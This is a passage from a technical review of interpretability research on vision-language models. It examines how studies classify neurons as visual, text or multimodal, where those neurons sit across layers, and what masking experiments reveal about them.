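The best reply from those who think neurons specialize comes from comparing how the same model handles pictures and words. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a visual and a written form. In one task, the model counts the bananas in either a picture or a written list of objects, and the question is the same for both.

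For each form, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if a component's activation were replaced with its activation from a prompt with a different answer. A component is an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) or a single feed-forward neuron, at a particular token position. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked components that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. These sets, called circuits, contained on average 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures.

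The two circuits for a task had only 18% of their components in common on average. To correct for chance, the researchers compared the overlap with that of random circuits of the same sizes:

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - \text{random overlap}}{1 - \text{random overlap}}$$

The corrected overlap is 0% when two circuits share no more than random ones would, and 100% when they are identical. It was close to 0% on the tokens that hold the picture or the list, 12% on the question and 38% on the last token, where the answer appears. The 12% is the most surprising figure because the question uses the same words in both forms.

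However, the circuits often did the same job with different components. When the researchers replaced one circuit's question components or last-token components with the other's, performance barely changed. Replacing the components that process the picture or the list in this way worked no better than using random ones. The clearest specialisation is therefore on the tokens that hold the data, and later in the model different neurons can fill the same role.

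The method is biased against neurons that behave the same way whatever the answer is. A neuron that handles grammar, for example, behaves almost identically whether the answer is two bananas or three, so the method gives it a low score and leaves it out of both circuits, even if it is essential to both. *NeuPAT* would count the same neuron as shared. The 12% and 38% are also averages over neurons and attention heads, not neurons alone.

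The correction for chance can still be applied to *NeuPAT*'s groups. Its text and picture sets share 45% of the neurons and together cover 85%, an overlap of 0.53, while random sets of the same size would overlap by 0.48. The corrected overlap is about 9%, slightly below the 12% that Nikankin and colleagues found on the question tokens, although the 9% is sensitive to rounding in the published shares.

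## Why the proportions differ from study to study

A neuron in LLaVA 1.5 might be tested on one sample, a picture of 576 image tokens with a description of 50 text tokens. Its activation might be 0.2 on 346 of the image tokens, 10 on three of the text tokens, and 0 on the rest. Depending on the selection criterion, it would be classified as visual, text or unknown.

| Criterion | Image tokens | Text tokens | Label |
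|---|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 0.60 | 0.06 | Visual |
| Modality entropy (0.30 nats) | 0.91 of the scaled total | 0.09 of the scaled total | Visual |
| Mean activation | 0.12 | 0.60 | Text |
| Maximum activation | 0.2 | 10 | Text |
| Xu and colleagues' threshold rule | 0 tokens above 2 | 3 tokens above 3 | Text |
| The same rule, but with more than three strong text tokens required | 0 tokens above 2 | 3 tokens above 3 | Unknown |

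Every number in the table correctly describes the same 626 activations. Frequency ignores how strongly the neuron fires, so the faint response to most of the picture outweighs the response to the three words. The mean and the maximum take strength into account, so the words outweigh the picture. The last two rows differ only in whether three words with strong activations are enough. Most studies use many samples, but more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because a neuron that behaved like this on every picture would still get the same conflicting labels.

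The importance score in *NeuPAT* would also point towards text. If the neuron's output weights have size 1, it scores 2.45 on the 50 words alone and 0.71 on the picture and words together. The three words with the picture supply 96% of the squared activation behind the 0.71. The contribution score can't be worked out from these numbers, because it also depends on the neuron's output weights and its activation on the last token.

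### The published proportions

The main published figures differ in almost every respect that matters.

| Study and model | Data | Unit | Score and cut-off | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, LLaVA 1.5 7B | 23,000 photographs with descriptions | Neuron | One type in over 80% of the 50 strongest samples | 5.4% visual, 14.2% text, 5.5% multimodal, 5.7% unknown | All 352,256 neurons |
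| Xu and colleagues, InternVL 2.5 8B | The same | Neuron | The same | 8.6% visual, 5.6% text, 3.5% multimodal, 12.8% unknown | All 458,752 neurons |
| *NeuPAT*, Qwen3-4B | 2,048 text-only prompts and 2,048 samples with pictures | Neuron | The fewest neurons that hold 80% of a layer's importance, for each modality | About 45% shared, 20% text, 20% vision, 15% reserve | The neurons of a layer |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | Text, image and video benchmarks | Neuron | The highest scores, up to a quota | 2% "modality-specific" | All neurons, fixed in advance |
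| *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, InstructBLIP | Questions about facts, with and without pictures | Neuron | The 1,000 largest contributions to the answer | Overlap of 0.022 between text and visual neurons | The selected neurons only |
| Nikankin and colleagues, three assistants | Five tasks in visual and written form | Attention head or neuron, at one token position | The fewest components that reproduce 80% of performance | 7% for text, 15% for pictures | All components |

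Only the two rows from Xu and colleagues can be compared directly, because they use the same rule and the same kind of data. The 5.5% of multimodal neurons in LLaVA 1.5 and the 45% of shared neurons in Qwen3-4B measure different things. To count as multimodal in LLaVA 1.5, a neuron has to respond strongly to both the picture and the words in at least 41 of its 50 best samples. A shared neuron in Qwen3-4B only has to rank in roughly the upper two thirds of its layer on both sets of inputs, which many neurons could do without coming close to the LLaVA 1.5 threshold.

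As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run all of these criteria on one model. Huang and colleagues came closest, combining several scores with four ways of choosing neurons, all on Qwen2-VL with the 2% quota. With the chosen neurons masked, the model scored from 0.17 to 0.90 depending on the combination, and with random neurons masked it scored about 0.90. The combinations must therefore have picked quite different neurons. But these scores measure the damage from masking, so they don't show how the proportions of each type would change.

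### More image tokens than text tokens

The made-up neuron's activations add up to 69 on the picture and 30 on the words. A criterion based on totals would label it visual, but one based on means would label it text. Most researchers avoid totals for this reason, but averages and frequencies also depend on the number of tokens. If the description had only 20 words, with the same three strong responses, the text frequency would rise from 0.06 to 0.15 and the entropy from 0.30 to 0.50. With 100 words, the entropy would be 0.19. The neuron seems more or less selective depending on how many words it doesn't respond to.

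The threshold rule counts tokens, which makes the visual test easier to pass by chance than the text test. A neuron with no preference for images or text might fire strongly on a random 1% of all tokens. In a sample with 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens, it would have a 68% chance of passing the visual test, which needs at least five tokens, but only a 1.4% chance of passing the text test, which needs at least three. About two thirds of the samples would count as visual and most of the rest as unknown.

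This also makes it risky to apply the rule to other models. Five of InstructBLIP's 32 image tokens make up 16% of the picture, so the random neuron would almost never pass the visual test there. In LLaVA 1.5, chance makes visual labels more likely, yet Xu and colleagues found more than twice as many text neurons as visual neurons. The token counts therefore probably don't explain the surplus of text neurons.

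### Image tokens that carry little information

A rule that treats all image tokens alike assumes that each one describes its patch of the picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that many of the image tokens in LLaVA 1.5 do not. They took 10,000 photographs from COCO, grouped the tokens that come out of the projector by similarity, and compared the groups across pictures. They identified three kinds of token:

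- **Sink tokens** are nearly the same in every picture. Some of them attract a lot of attention in the language model, although they say almost nothing about the picture.
- **Dead tokens** are also nearly the same in every picture, and the language model pays them little attention. They make up about 30% of the image tokens.
- **Alive tokens** carry the information about the particular picture. They make up about 60%.

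The largest group, the dead tokens, had an average cosine similarity above 0.98 from one picture to another. When Fan and colleagues removed the dead tokens from the input, LLaVA 1.5's average over a range of benchmarks rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other image tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Removing the sink tokens left it almost unchanged, at 52.8.

About 230 of the 576 image tokens are sink or dead tokens, which matters for counting neurons. The made-up neuron fires on 346 image tokens, a frequency of 0.60. Those could be exactly the alive tokens, in which case it fires on every informative patch. They could also be all 230 uninformative tokens and 116 of the alive ones, in which case its frequency on informative tokens would be 0.34.

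The threshold rule has the same weakness. The dead tokens barely change through the language model, so a neuron that fires strongly on one of them will probably fire on most of them, in every picture. It would pass the visual test and get a confident visual label without detecting anything in the pictures. Some sink tokens point in nearly the same direction as the marker that opens every text after the second layer's feed-forward step, so a neuron that detects this marker would also respond to these image tokens.

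Nobody has measured how many of the 5.4% of neurons classed as visual in LLaVA 1.5 are of this kind, though repeating the count with only the alive tokens would show this. The correction may also apply only to some models. Fan and colleagues found the same groups in the 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA 1.5 but not in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. They trace the dead tokens to the last layers of CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA. They did not report on InternVL 2.5, so it is unclear whether differences in its image tokens explain why it has more visual neurons than LLaVA 1.5.

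### Captions and text-only prompts

The text also differs between studies. Xu and colleagues used descriptions of photographs, in which the text tokens come after the picture, so attention has already mixed information from the picture into them. In *NeuPAT*, the text-only prompts have no picture before them, and many are about code or mathematics.

A neuron that fires on the brackets in program code would probably count as a text neuron in *NeuPAT* but as an unknown neuron under the threshold rule. The 5.7% of neurons classed as unknown in LLaVA 1.5 may include many like it. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that unknown neurons may be redundant ones that training did not optimise well. Testing the unknown neurons on code and on other languages would help decide between the two explanations.

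Huang and colleagues found some direct evidence that the choice of data matters. They repeated the selection with every combination of four datasets, and the model's average score after masking ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. On questions about videos, masking neurons chosen with the video dataset alone cut accuracy from 0.51 to 0.32. When they chose neurons with the video dataset and a captioning dataset together, accuracy after masking was 0.52. They attribute this to the single instruction repeated throughout the captioning dataset.

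The number of samples seems less likely to explain the differences between studies than the mix of subjects. *NeuPAT* varied the size of each set from 512 to 4,096 samples, and the trained model's average scores changed by about half a point at most. It did not vary the mix of subjects.

### Quotas and cut-offs

Some of the published percentages largely reflect the researchers' choice of cut-off. The clearest case is Huang and colleagues' 2%, which they chose because masking 1% of the neurons had little effect and masking 5% nearly destroyed the model's performance.

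The 80% rule in *NeuPAT* leaves more room for the data, since the number of neurons it keeps depends on how evenly importance is spread. To see how much the cut-off matters, assume that the scores in a layer lie evenly between a fifth of the highest score and the highest score. This matches the published result that about 65% of neurons hold 80% of the importance. Assume also that a neuron's importance for text has nothing to do with its importance for pictures. The four groups would then have these sizes:

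| Share of importance kept | Neurons kept for each modality | Shared | Text | Vision | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 19% | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| 80% | 65% | 42% | 23% | 23% | 12% |
| 90% | 79% | 62% | 17% | 17% | 4% |

The neurons are the same in every row, but at 60% the reserve neurons are the largest group and at 90% the shared neurons are a clear majority. The real rankings are not completely unrelated, so the real figures would differ somewhat, but the general pattern would be the same.

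The researchers tried cut-offs of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and compared the model's performance after training with each. Raising the cut-off from 60% to 90% increased the average score on text benchmarks from 47.80 to 49.08 but lowered it on picture benchmarks from 61.59 to 59.89. They chose 80% to balance the two. This is a sensible way to choose a training setting, but it means that the 45% figure for shared neurons depends on a trade-off between benchmarks, not on a natural boundary between types of neuron.

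Xu and colleagues did not fix the size of each type in advance when they counted neurons. But to show where the types lie in the model, they took the top 3% of all neurons for each type, or about 10,000. That is more than half of the clearly visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5 but only about a fifth of the clearly text neurons, so the equal quotas hide how much more common the text neurons are.

### Separate groups or a continuum

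The choice of cut-off would matter much less if most neurons responded either almost entirely to pictures or almost entirely to words, because any cut-off in the gap between the two groups would give about the same proportions. If preferences vary smoothly, there is no gap, and different cut-offs give different proportions.

The best evidence on this comes from the histograms in which Xu and colleagues show how many neurons have each probability of belonging to a type. They describe a small portion of neurons whose probability of being visual is close to 1, along with many neurons of uncertain type. For the unknown type, they also give the share of neurons above several cut-offs, because they removed these neurons in a later test:

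| Minimum probability of being unknown | Share of LLaVA 1.5's neurons |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 6.4% |
| 0.7 | 10.2% |
| 0.6 | 14.6% |

Each time the cut-off drops by 0.1, the share of neurons classed as unknown grows by between 3.2 and 4.4 percentage points. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the group more than four times as large. If the unknown neurons formed a separate group, their share would stay level over some range of cut-offs, but it never does. The same figures aren't available for the visual, text and multimodal types, so this is good evidence of a continuum only for the unknown type.

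Xu and colleagues' method may make the types look more separate than they are. A neuron that always has five image tokens above the activation cut-off, and no strong text tokens, gets a probability of 1 of being visual, while one that always has four gets a probability of 0. The two behave almost identically but end up at opposite ends of the histogram. To test for separate groups, we would need a histogram of something that doesn't already contain a cut-off, such as the difference between a neuron's average response to pictures and to words.

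In *NeuPAT*, sorting the neurons of each layer by preference score puts the text neurons towards one end, the vision neurons towards the other, and most of the shared and reserve neurons in between. The four groups are defined by boundaries on two continuous dimensions, preference and overall importance, so neurons on either side of a boundary can be almost the same.

The proportions also depend on how each neuron's label is chosen. If each neuron in LLaVA 1.5 gets its most probable type, even when that probability is low, text-prone neurons are the most common and the other three types are about equally frequent. The same method gives noticeably more visual-prone neurons and fewer text-prone ones in InternVL 2.5. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because InternVL 2.5 puts more emphasis on processing visual data, including video and several images at once.

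### Sorting learned features instead of neurons

If single neurons mix several concepts, the features of a sparse autoencoder might divide more cleanly into visual, text and multimodal types. Some recent work supports this, but the result depends on how researchers train the autoencoder.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained five autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. They used 1.2 million captioned pictures and balanced the numbers of image and text tokens, since the features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on its training data. They describe the model's representations of pictures and words as "quite disjoint", though less so in deeper layers. This fits the results of an experiment in which they tried to change what the model described by adding a vector to the image tokens for the difference between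 two kinds of object, such as hay and pizza. Vectors made from pictures worked, but vectors made from the corresponding words did no better than random ones.

In the same study, combinations of features reproduced the effect of these vectors better than combinations of neurons, and about 20 features were enough for most of the effect. This suggests that features represent visual concepts more compactly than neurons do. The autoencoder is less reliable on text. When the researchers replaced the vectors of the image tokens with its reconstructions, accuracy on question answering fell only slightly. Replacing the vectors of all tokens reduced accuracy almost to chance, probably because they had trained the autoencoder on captions and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Its text features may therefore reflect captions more than how the model handles text in general.

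*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) gives a different impression of LLaVA 1.5. For each of several object classes, the researchers compared the 1% of features most active on images of the class with the 1% most active on text about it. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes, a result the researchers call preliminary and qualitative. Most features could still respond to only one kind of input, with a small number of shared features near the top of both lists.

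*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that the method affects the split. It scored each feature from 0 (active only on text) to 1 (active only on images) in CLIP and three similar models, which turn a whole picture or caption into a single vector. Standard autoencoders learned features that mostly belonged to one modality or the other. A variant based on matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left out, gave a much flatter distribution with many features near 0.5. Both kinds of autoencoder were applied to the same models, so the difference came from the autoencoders. These models aren't LLaVA-style assistants, but there is no obvious reason why the problem would be limited to them.

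Features also mix concepts, particularly for pictures. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a feature for a park bench can also fire on the grass around it. The researchers scored how consistently each feature stands for a single concept. In layer 15, a standard autoencoder averaged 0.869 for text and 0.492 for pictures. They also trained an autoencoder to keep its features within connected regions of the image. In layer 5, this raised the share of features with matching explanations for pictures and words by 4.3%, although the model was unchanged.

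Transcoders, which learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output using sparse features, raise the same problem. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports many near-duplicate visual features that fire together in Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. If a transcoder has thirty near-identical features for blue sky and one for the word "sky", a count would show thirty visual features and one text feature for a single concept. A transcoder can also miss features that its training data doesn't cover. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which also studies Gemma 3, notes that its 500 million training tokens may not cover rarer links between pictures and words. Features may be easier to label than neurons, but the percentage of each type still depends on how many features training creates for each concept.

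## Which layers hold each type

Researchers also use the labels to work out when a model combines a picture with words. If visual and text neurons filled the lower layers and multimodal neurons the upper ones, the model would seem to process the two inputs separately at first and join them late. Published layer profiles give conflicting evidence on this, and in one case two groups drew opposite conclusions from similar patterns.

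### The published profiles

Xu and colleagues took the top 3% of LLaVA 1.5's neurons for each type and counted how many fall in each of the model's 32 layers. Visual and text neurons were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the last ones, while multimodal neurons were more common in the last layers. The top 10,000 neurons of each type in InternVL 2.5, which also has 32 layers, follow the same trend. Xu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers learn to process images and text separately and the upper layers learn to reason about them together.

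This tendency has exceptions. The examples of visual neurons include one for groups of people in layer 2, one for cakes and desserts in layer 3 and one for roads and paths in layer 16, but also one in layer 27. A neuron as low as layer 3 can probably respond to something as specific as cake because the image tokens come from CLIP, which has already done much of the object recognition.

Huang and colleagues plotted how modality-specific neurons are distributed across the layers of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio, using every combination of their datasets. Most of these neurons are in the shallow layers, and a small portion are in the final ones. The researchers conclude that the modalities mainly converge in the shallow layers.

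Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both find that neurons for single modalities are concentrated in the lower layers. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that those layers process images and text separately, while Huang and colleagues think the two come together there. Part of the difference comes from how they label neurons. Xu and colleagues require a visual neuron to respond weakly to text, while Huang and colleagues let the same neuron count for several modalities. If most of Huang and colleagues' shallow neurons are on both the image and text lists, those layers do handle both kinds of input. If the lists barely overlap, the results fit Xu and colleagues' account better. Counting the overlap in each layer would show which interpretation is right.

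*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* reports that the distribution of neurons across layers varies by model. In InstructBLIP, text neurons cluster in the deeper layers, while visual and multimodal neurons lie noticeably lower. In LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL, neurons of all types cluster in the deeper layers. This contradicts the trend Xu and colleagues found for visual and text neurons, even though both groups studied the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA 1.5.

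The researchers attribute the contrast to the models' designs. InstructBLIP compresses the image before the language model receives it, while LLaVA projects the image features directly, which they call late fusion. But in both designs the image tokens enter the language model at its first layer, so "late" can only refer to where the high-scoring neurons appear. Their worked example doesn't show the contrast. For the question about the Angora rabbit, InstructBLIP's top text and visual neurons are both in layer 20, and LLaVA's top neurons are in layers 24 and 28.

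In *NeuPAT*, shared neurons are the largest group in most layers and are not concentrated at either end of the model, though the proportions vary from layer to layer.

| Study and model | Neurons placed | Reported profile | Probable effect of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL 2.5 | The most typical 10,000 or so of each type | Visual and text early and middle, multimodal late | Depends on whether the cut-offs apply to raw or rescaled activations |
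| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio | The 2% with the highest activation scores | Mostly shallow, a few in the last layers | Favours layers with large activations |
| *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, InstructBLIP | The 50 to 1,000 largest contributions to the answer | Text deep, visual and multimodal shallower | Favours late layers |
| The same, LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL | The same | All deep | The same |
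| *NeuPAT*, Qwen3-4B | The neurons that hold 80% of each layer's importance | Shared largest in most layers | Evens out differences between layers |

### How the scores shape the profiles

The table's last column is mostly inferred from how the scores work, since none of these papers measures its own score's bias towards certain layers.

Huang and colleagues compare raw activation scores across layers whenever they let the number of neurons per layer vary. Suppose the scores in two layers follow exponential distributions that differ only in scale, with one layer's scores twice as large. If we took the top 2% of the two layers together, we would choose 3.9% of the neurons in the layer with larger scores and 0.15% of those in the other, so about 96% of the chosen neurons would come from the first. The concentration in Qwen2-VL's shallow layers could arise this way, but only if activations there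 are larger.

Some of the paper's own results suggest that the concentration in shallow layers isn't a good guide to importance. The researchers selected neurons using ten combinations of scores, either with a quota for each layer or freely across layers, and then masked them. With equal numbers for each modality, free selection did more damage in seven of the ten cases, usually by only 0.02. When the numbers for each modality could also vary, the quotas did more damage in six of the ten. The two largest differences were in opposite directions. With neurons chosen by the maximum alone, the model scored 0.66 under the quotas and 0.85 under free selection, but with an equal mix of mean and maximum it scored 0.82 under the quotas and 0.17 under free selection. If the important neurons were concentrated in the shallow layers, free selection should have found them more reliably.

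The contribution score in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* probably favours late layers, because it leaves out a neuron's indirect effects. For a neuron in layer 5 of a 32-layer model, the score ignores any effect the neuron has by changing what the 26 later layers compute. A neuron in the last layer can affect the answer only directly, so the score captures its whole effect. This could explain why all of LLaVA's lists are deep, and why they conflict with Xu and colleagues' profile.

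This bias affects a model's text, visual and multimodal lists in the same way, so the gap between InstructBLIP's lists is better evidence than their absolute depth. However, the generic neurons that top the visual list are often in shallower layers when a picture is hard to recognise, so part of the gap may come from pictures that InstructBLIP failed to identify rather than from a separate route for visual knowledge. Repeating the comparison on only the pictures it identifies correctly would test this.

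*NeuPAT*, by contrast, applies its 80% rule within each layer. If one layer's activations were ten times as large as another's but distributed the same way, the two layers' groups would be the same size. Group sizes can still vary, because importance may be spread more evenly in some layers than in others, but they can't be used to show that pictures matter more in layer 5 than in layer 25. This variation seems to have a small effect on training. When the researchers gave every layer the same selection ratio instead, average scores fell by 0.63 points on three text benchmarks and by 0.50 on three picture benchmarks.

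In Xu and colleagues' method, the bias depends on whether the cut-offs apply to raw activations or to activations rescaled to each neuron's peak. Rescaling removes the advantage of layers with larger activations. With raw activations, samples from those layers would pass both the visual and the text test more often, so the layers would appear to have more multimodal neurons. The rise in multimodal neurons in the last layers could then be partly due to larger activations.

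Ties may also affect the layer counts, because a neuron's probability of being a text neuron can take only 51 values and many neurons will tie at the cutoff for the top 10,000. A sorting program that keeps tied neurons in their original order would take those in the lowest layers first, making text neurons look more concentrated there. There is no sign that this happened, but listing the number of tied neurons in each layer could rule it out.

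### Why attention totals are a poor guide

The scores can shape the profiles, so evidence that doesn't use labels is helpful. Huang and colleagues' attention totals are hard to reconcile with their conclusion about the lower layers. If most information stays in its own set of tokens, as they argue, only a small part of it can converge anywhere.

There is also direct evidence that attention can be large where no useful information flows, so attention totals can mislead. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video and sound as well as text. In the 3-billion-weight version, the last token's attention to the video fades through most of the network, then jumps at layer 31 and stays high until the final layer, 35. Going by attention alone, the model would seem to use the video again just before it answers.

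The researchers traced the jump to a few video tokens, usually the first in a frame, whose vectors are much larger than those of other tokens. These are attention sinks, like the sink tokens in LLaVA 1.5. Although the attention was large, the model didn't need it. Accuracy on a four-way multiple-choice benchmark stayed at 42.24% when the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the video from layer 31 onwards, and was 42.52% when they blocked all text tokens from attending to both video and sound.

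### Where the picture reaches the words

Blocking attention gives better evidence than adding it up, because it shows what the model loses without it. Suharitdamrong and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, and blocked one route at a time in a seven-layer window that they moved through the whole network. Blocking the routes between video frames, or between video and sound, hurt the answers most in the early and middle layers. Blocking the question tokens from reading the video and sound hurt most in the middle layers, and blocking the last token from reading the question hurt most in the late layers. They found no direct flow from the video or sound to the last token.

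The strength of each route depended on the question. Exchange between video and sound mattered most when the model had to work out what someone said at a certain moment, and little when the pictures were enough. The order of the steps was the same for all five groups of tasks, and the researchers report that it also holds in the 7-billion-parameter version and in another family of models, Video-SALMONN2 Plus. The order changes when the input consists of several separate pictures and sound clips with text between them, and the information then takes parallel routes to the answer.

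Zhang and colleagues found the same order in LLaVA 1.5, but the transfer came earlier, in the lowest layers and around layer 10 of 40. In the audio-visual models, the transfer happens at a depth closer to that in *What's in the Image?*.

In Xin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Adaptive Token Selection for Efficient Omni-Modal LLMs*, the researchers asked when the model no longer needs the picture at all. They removed all of the visual tokens, all of the sound tokens, or both, at one layer after another in three models that process video and sound, and recorded performance on a benchmark called WorldSense. Once removed, the tokens were missing from every later layer. The effect depended on the depth of the removal:

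| Where the tokens are removed | Effect on performance | In a 28-layer model | In a 48-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | Collapse | Up to about layer 14 | Up to about layer 24 |
| From 50% to about 80% of the depth | Moderate loss, shrinking with depth | About layers 14 to 22 | About layers 24 to 38 |
| After about 80% | Almost none | After about layer 22 | After about layer 38 |

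Xin and colleagues then used the pattern to make the models faster. Their method keeps a reduced set of visual and sound tokens through the first half of the layers, discards more of them in the middle and removes the rest in the last fifth. Qwen2.5-Omni retained 94.9% of its original performance with an average of 10% of the tokens kept.

Removing tokens and blocking attention test different things, which may explain why they give different depths. If attention from the question to the image is blocked only in layers 6 to 14, the model can make up for some of the loss in layer 15, so the damage shows where the transfer normally happens. If the image tokens are removed at layer 6, the model can't recover later, so removal does damage at any layer before the transfer is complete. Both kinds of evidence would fit a transfer that starts in the lowest layers, is strong by a quarter of the way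 up and finishes between half and four fifths of the way up.

The two 2026 studies share the Qwen2.5-Omni family, so they are not fully independent, and neither tested a LLaVA model. If Xin and colleagues' proportions held for the 32 layers of LLaVA 1.5 7B, the model would stop needing the image somewhere between about layers 16 and 26. One reason for caution is that Suharitdamrong and colleagues cite a concurrent study of audio-visual captioning that places the integration in deep layers. Another is that Salazar and colleagues found Qwen3-VL answered questions about what an object is from the image tokens when the text tokens carried a conflicting answer. Reading the image tokens directly can therefore matter, but their result doesn't show at which layers this happens.

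This evidence favours early-to-middle fusion, if fusion means that information from the picture reaches the words. This is closer to Huang and colleagues' conclusion than to Xu and colleagues' explanation, although "lower layers" is too narrow because the audio-visual models still depend on the picture halfway through their layers. The evidence doesn't show that Huang and colleagues were right to infer this from where their neurons are, since most of those neurons could be in the lower layers whether or not the modalities combine there.

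### What the late multimodal neurons can do

The late rise in multimodal neurons still needs an explanation, because by the last layers the model seems to have finished taking information from the image. The problem is clearest in the final layer, layer 31, which contains one of Xu and colleagues' examples of a multimodal neuron. That neuron's output on an image token cannot affect the answer, because LLaVA calculates the answer from the last token alone and there is no later layer whose attention could move the information there.

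The neuron's response to the picture therefore can't affect the answer. That response can't have been directly trained either, since LLaVA's training loss is computed only on the words of the answer. The neuron probably learned its function on words and fires on image tokens because their vectors happen to resemble those words' vectors at that depth. This fits with Rajaram and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-NeXT's representations of pictures and words are less separate in deeper layers.

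In the few layers before the last, attention could still carry a neuron's response from an image token to the words, but the removal experiments suggest that this would have little effect on the output. The visual neuron in layer 27 of LLaVA 1.5 is about 85% of the way through the model. If LLaVA behaves like the audio-visual models, this neuron could fire strongly on every relevant image patch and barely affect what the model writes. Removing LLaVA's image tokens at each layer from 20 to 31 would test this.

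By contrast, text tokens already contain information from the picture by the last layers, and the model produces its answer from them. A late neuron that fires on text tokens can use information from both the picture and the words and still change the next word. This fits Xu and colleagues' idea that the upper layers reason about pictures and words together. But because this joint processing takes place on text tokens, a neuron can take part in it without ever responding to an image token, and Xu and colleagues' rule would then label it a text neuron.

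## What happens when labelled neurons are switched off

A neuron in the last layer of LLaVA 1.5 can fire strongly on a picture without affecting the answer, so knowing when it fires isn't enough to tell what the model uses it for. To find out, researchers mask chosen neurons by setting them to a fixed value, usually zero, and measure how far the model's score falls on a benchmark.

### What a correct label predicts

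Masking visual neurons should lower the model's scores on image tasks and leave its scores on text-only tasks almost unchanged. Masking text neurons should do the reverse, but it will probably harm image tasks as well, because a question about a picture contains words and the model answers in words.

Both results need a comparison with random neurons. Removing thousands of neurons of any kind may do some damage, so the random set should be the same size. It should also have the same number of neurons in each layer, because damage in an early layer affects every later one. For visual neurons, we can combine the measurements into one selectivity score:

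$$S = (\Delta_{\text{image}} - \Delta^{\text{rand}}_{\text{image}}) - (\Delta_{\text{text}} - \Delta^{\text{rand}}_{\text{text}})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the fall in score after masking the labelled neurons, and $\Delta^{\text{rand}}$ is the fall after masking the random ones. Suppose masking the visual neurons lowers the score by 20 points on an image task and 3 on a text task, while masking random neurons lowers it by 2 and 1. Then $S$ is 18 − 2 = 16, which supports the label. If masking the visual neurons instead lowers both scores by 40 points, $S$ is 38 − 39 = −1, which does not support the label even though the damage is much larger.

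Zhao and colleagues' comparison of rules for cultures was a simpler version of this test, and the entropy rule failed it.

Masking is less useful for confirming that a neuron is multimodal. Performance on both kinds of task should fall if the label is right, but it would also fall if masking damaged the model generally.

### Masking 2% of Qwen2-VL

Huang and colleagues masked neurons in Qwen2-VL and measured the effect on four benchmarks. TextVQA has questions about writing in photographs, COCO Caption tests image description, MSVD-QA has questions about short videos, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions without pictures. The researchers chose neurons using each of the 15 possible combinations of these datasets and set about 2% of the model's neurons to zero each time.

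The fall in the average score from 0.56 to 0.24 is the largest of the 15, and the median result is 0.41. The average also combines six numbers, three of which measure the same captions in different ways.

The paper reports that masking a random 2% of neurons has no effect, based on scores of 0.89 to 0.90 on one unnamed task. The task is probably TextVQA, where the intact model scores 0.90. The paper gives no random-masking result for MMLU, which would be needed to judge the damage to text.

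The results for neurons chosen with one dataset at a time are more informative than the average:

| Dataset used to choose the neurons | TextVQA | MSVD-QA | MMLU (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| COCO Caption | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Switching off the neurons chosen with video questions lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.69 to 0.44. Guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Switching off the neurons chosen with MMLU itself, which is text-only, lowered the score less.

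By default, Huang and colleagues mask the neurons for all token types together, so the set chosen with video questions includes neurons selected for the words of those questions. The table can show that the selected neurons matter, but not which type matters to which task, so it doesn't show that the video neurons are really text neurons.

The MMLU row comes closest to testing a single type, because MMLU supplies only text tokens and the special tokens that the model adds. Masking the neurons in this row lowered the score by 0.10 on MMLU, 0.03 on TextVQA and 0.01 on the video questions. Text neurons should produce this pattern, although the effect is small and the set may contain fewer neurons than the other sets.

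Huang and colleagues masked the text, special and image neurons separately, but only on captioning, where performance fell further as they masked more types. Masking the neurons for one type also reduced the last token's attention to tokens of that type. Both results are compatible with the labels, but neither includes a text-only task. They did not run MMLU with only the image neurons masked.

Every mask lowered Qwen2-Audio's MMLU score from 0.40 to 0.01 or less, far below what guessing would give. The model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form, so the score is a poor measure of the knowledge it retained. Its speech transcription score fell much less, from 0.94 to between 0.81 and 0.87 for six of the seven masks.

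### Five neurons that break LLaVA

A model can also fail completely after losing very few neurons. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked the neurons of LLaVA 1.5 7B by the size of their activations while the model described photographs of ten kinds of object. They then masked the neurons one after another, starting with those that had the largest activations.

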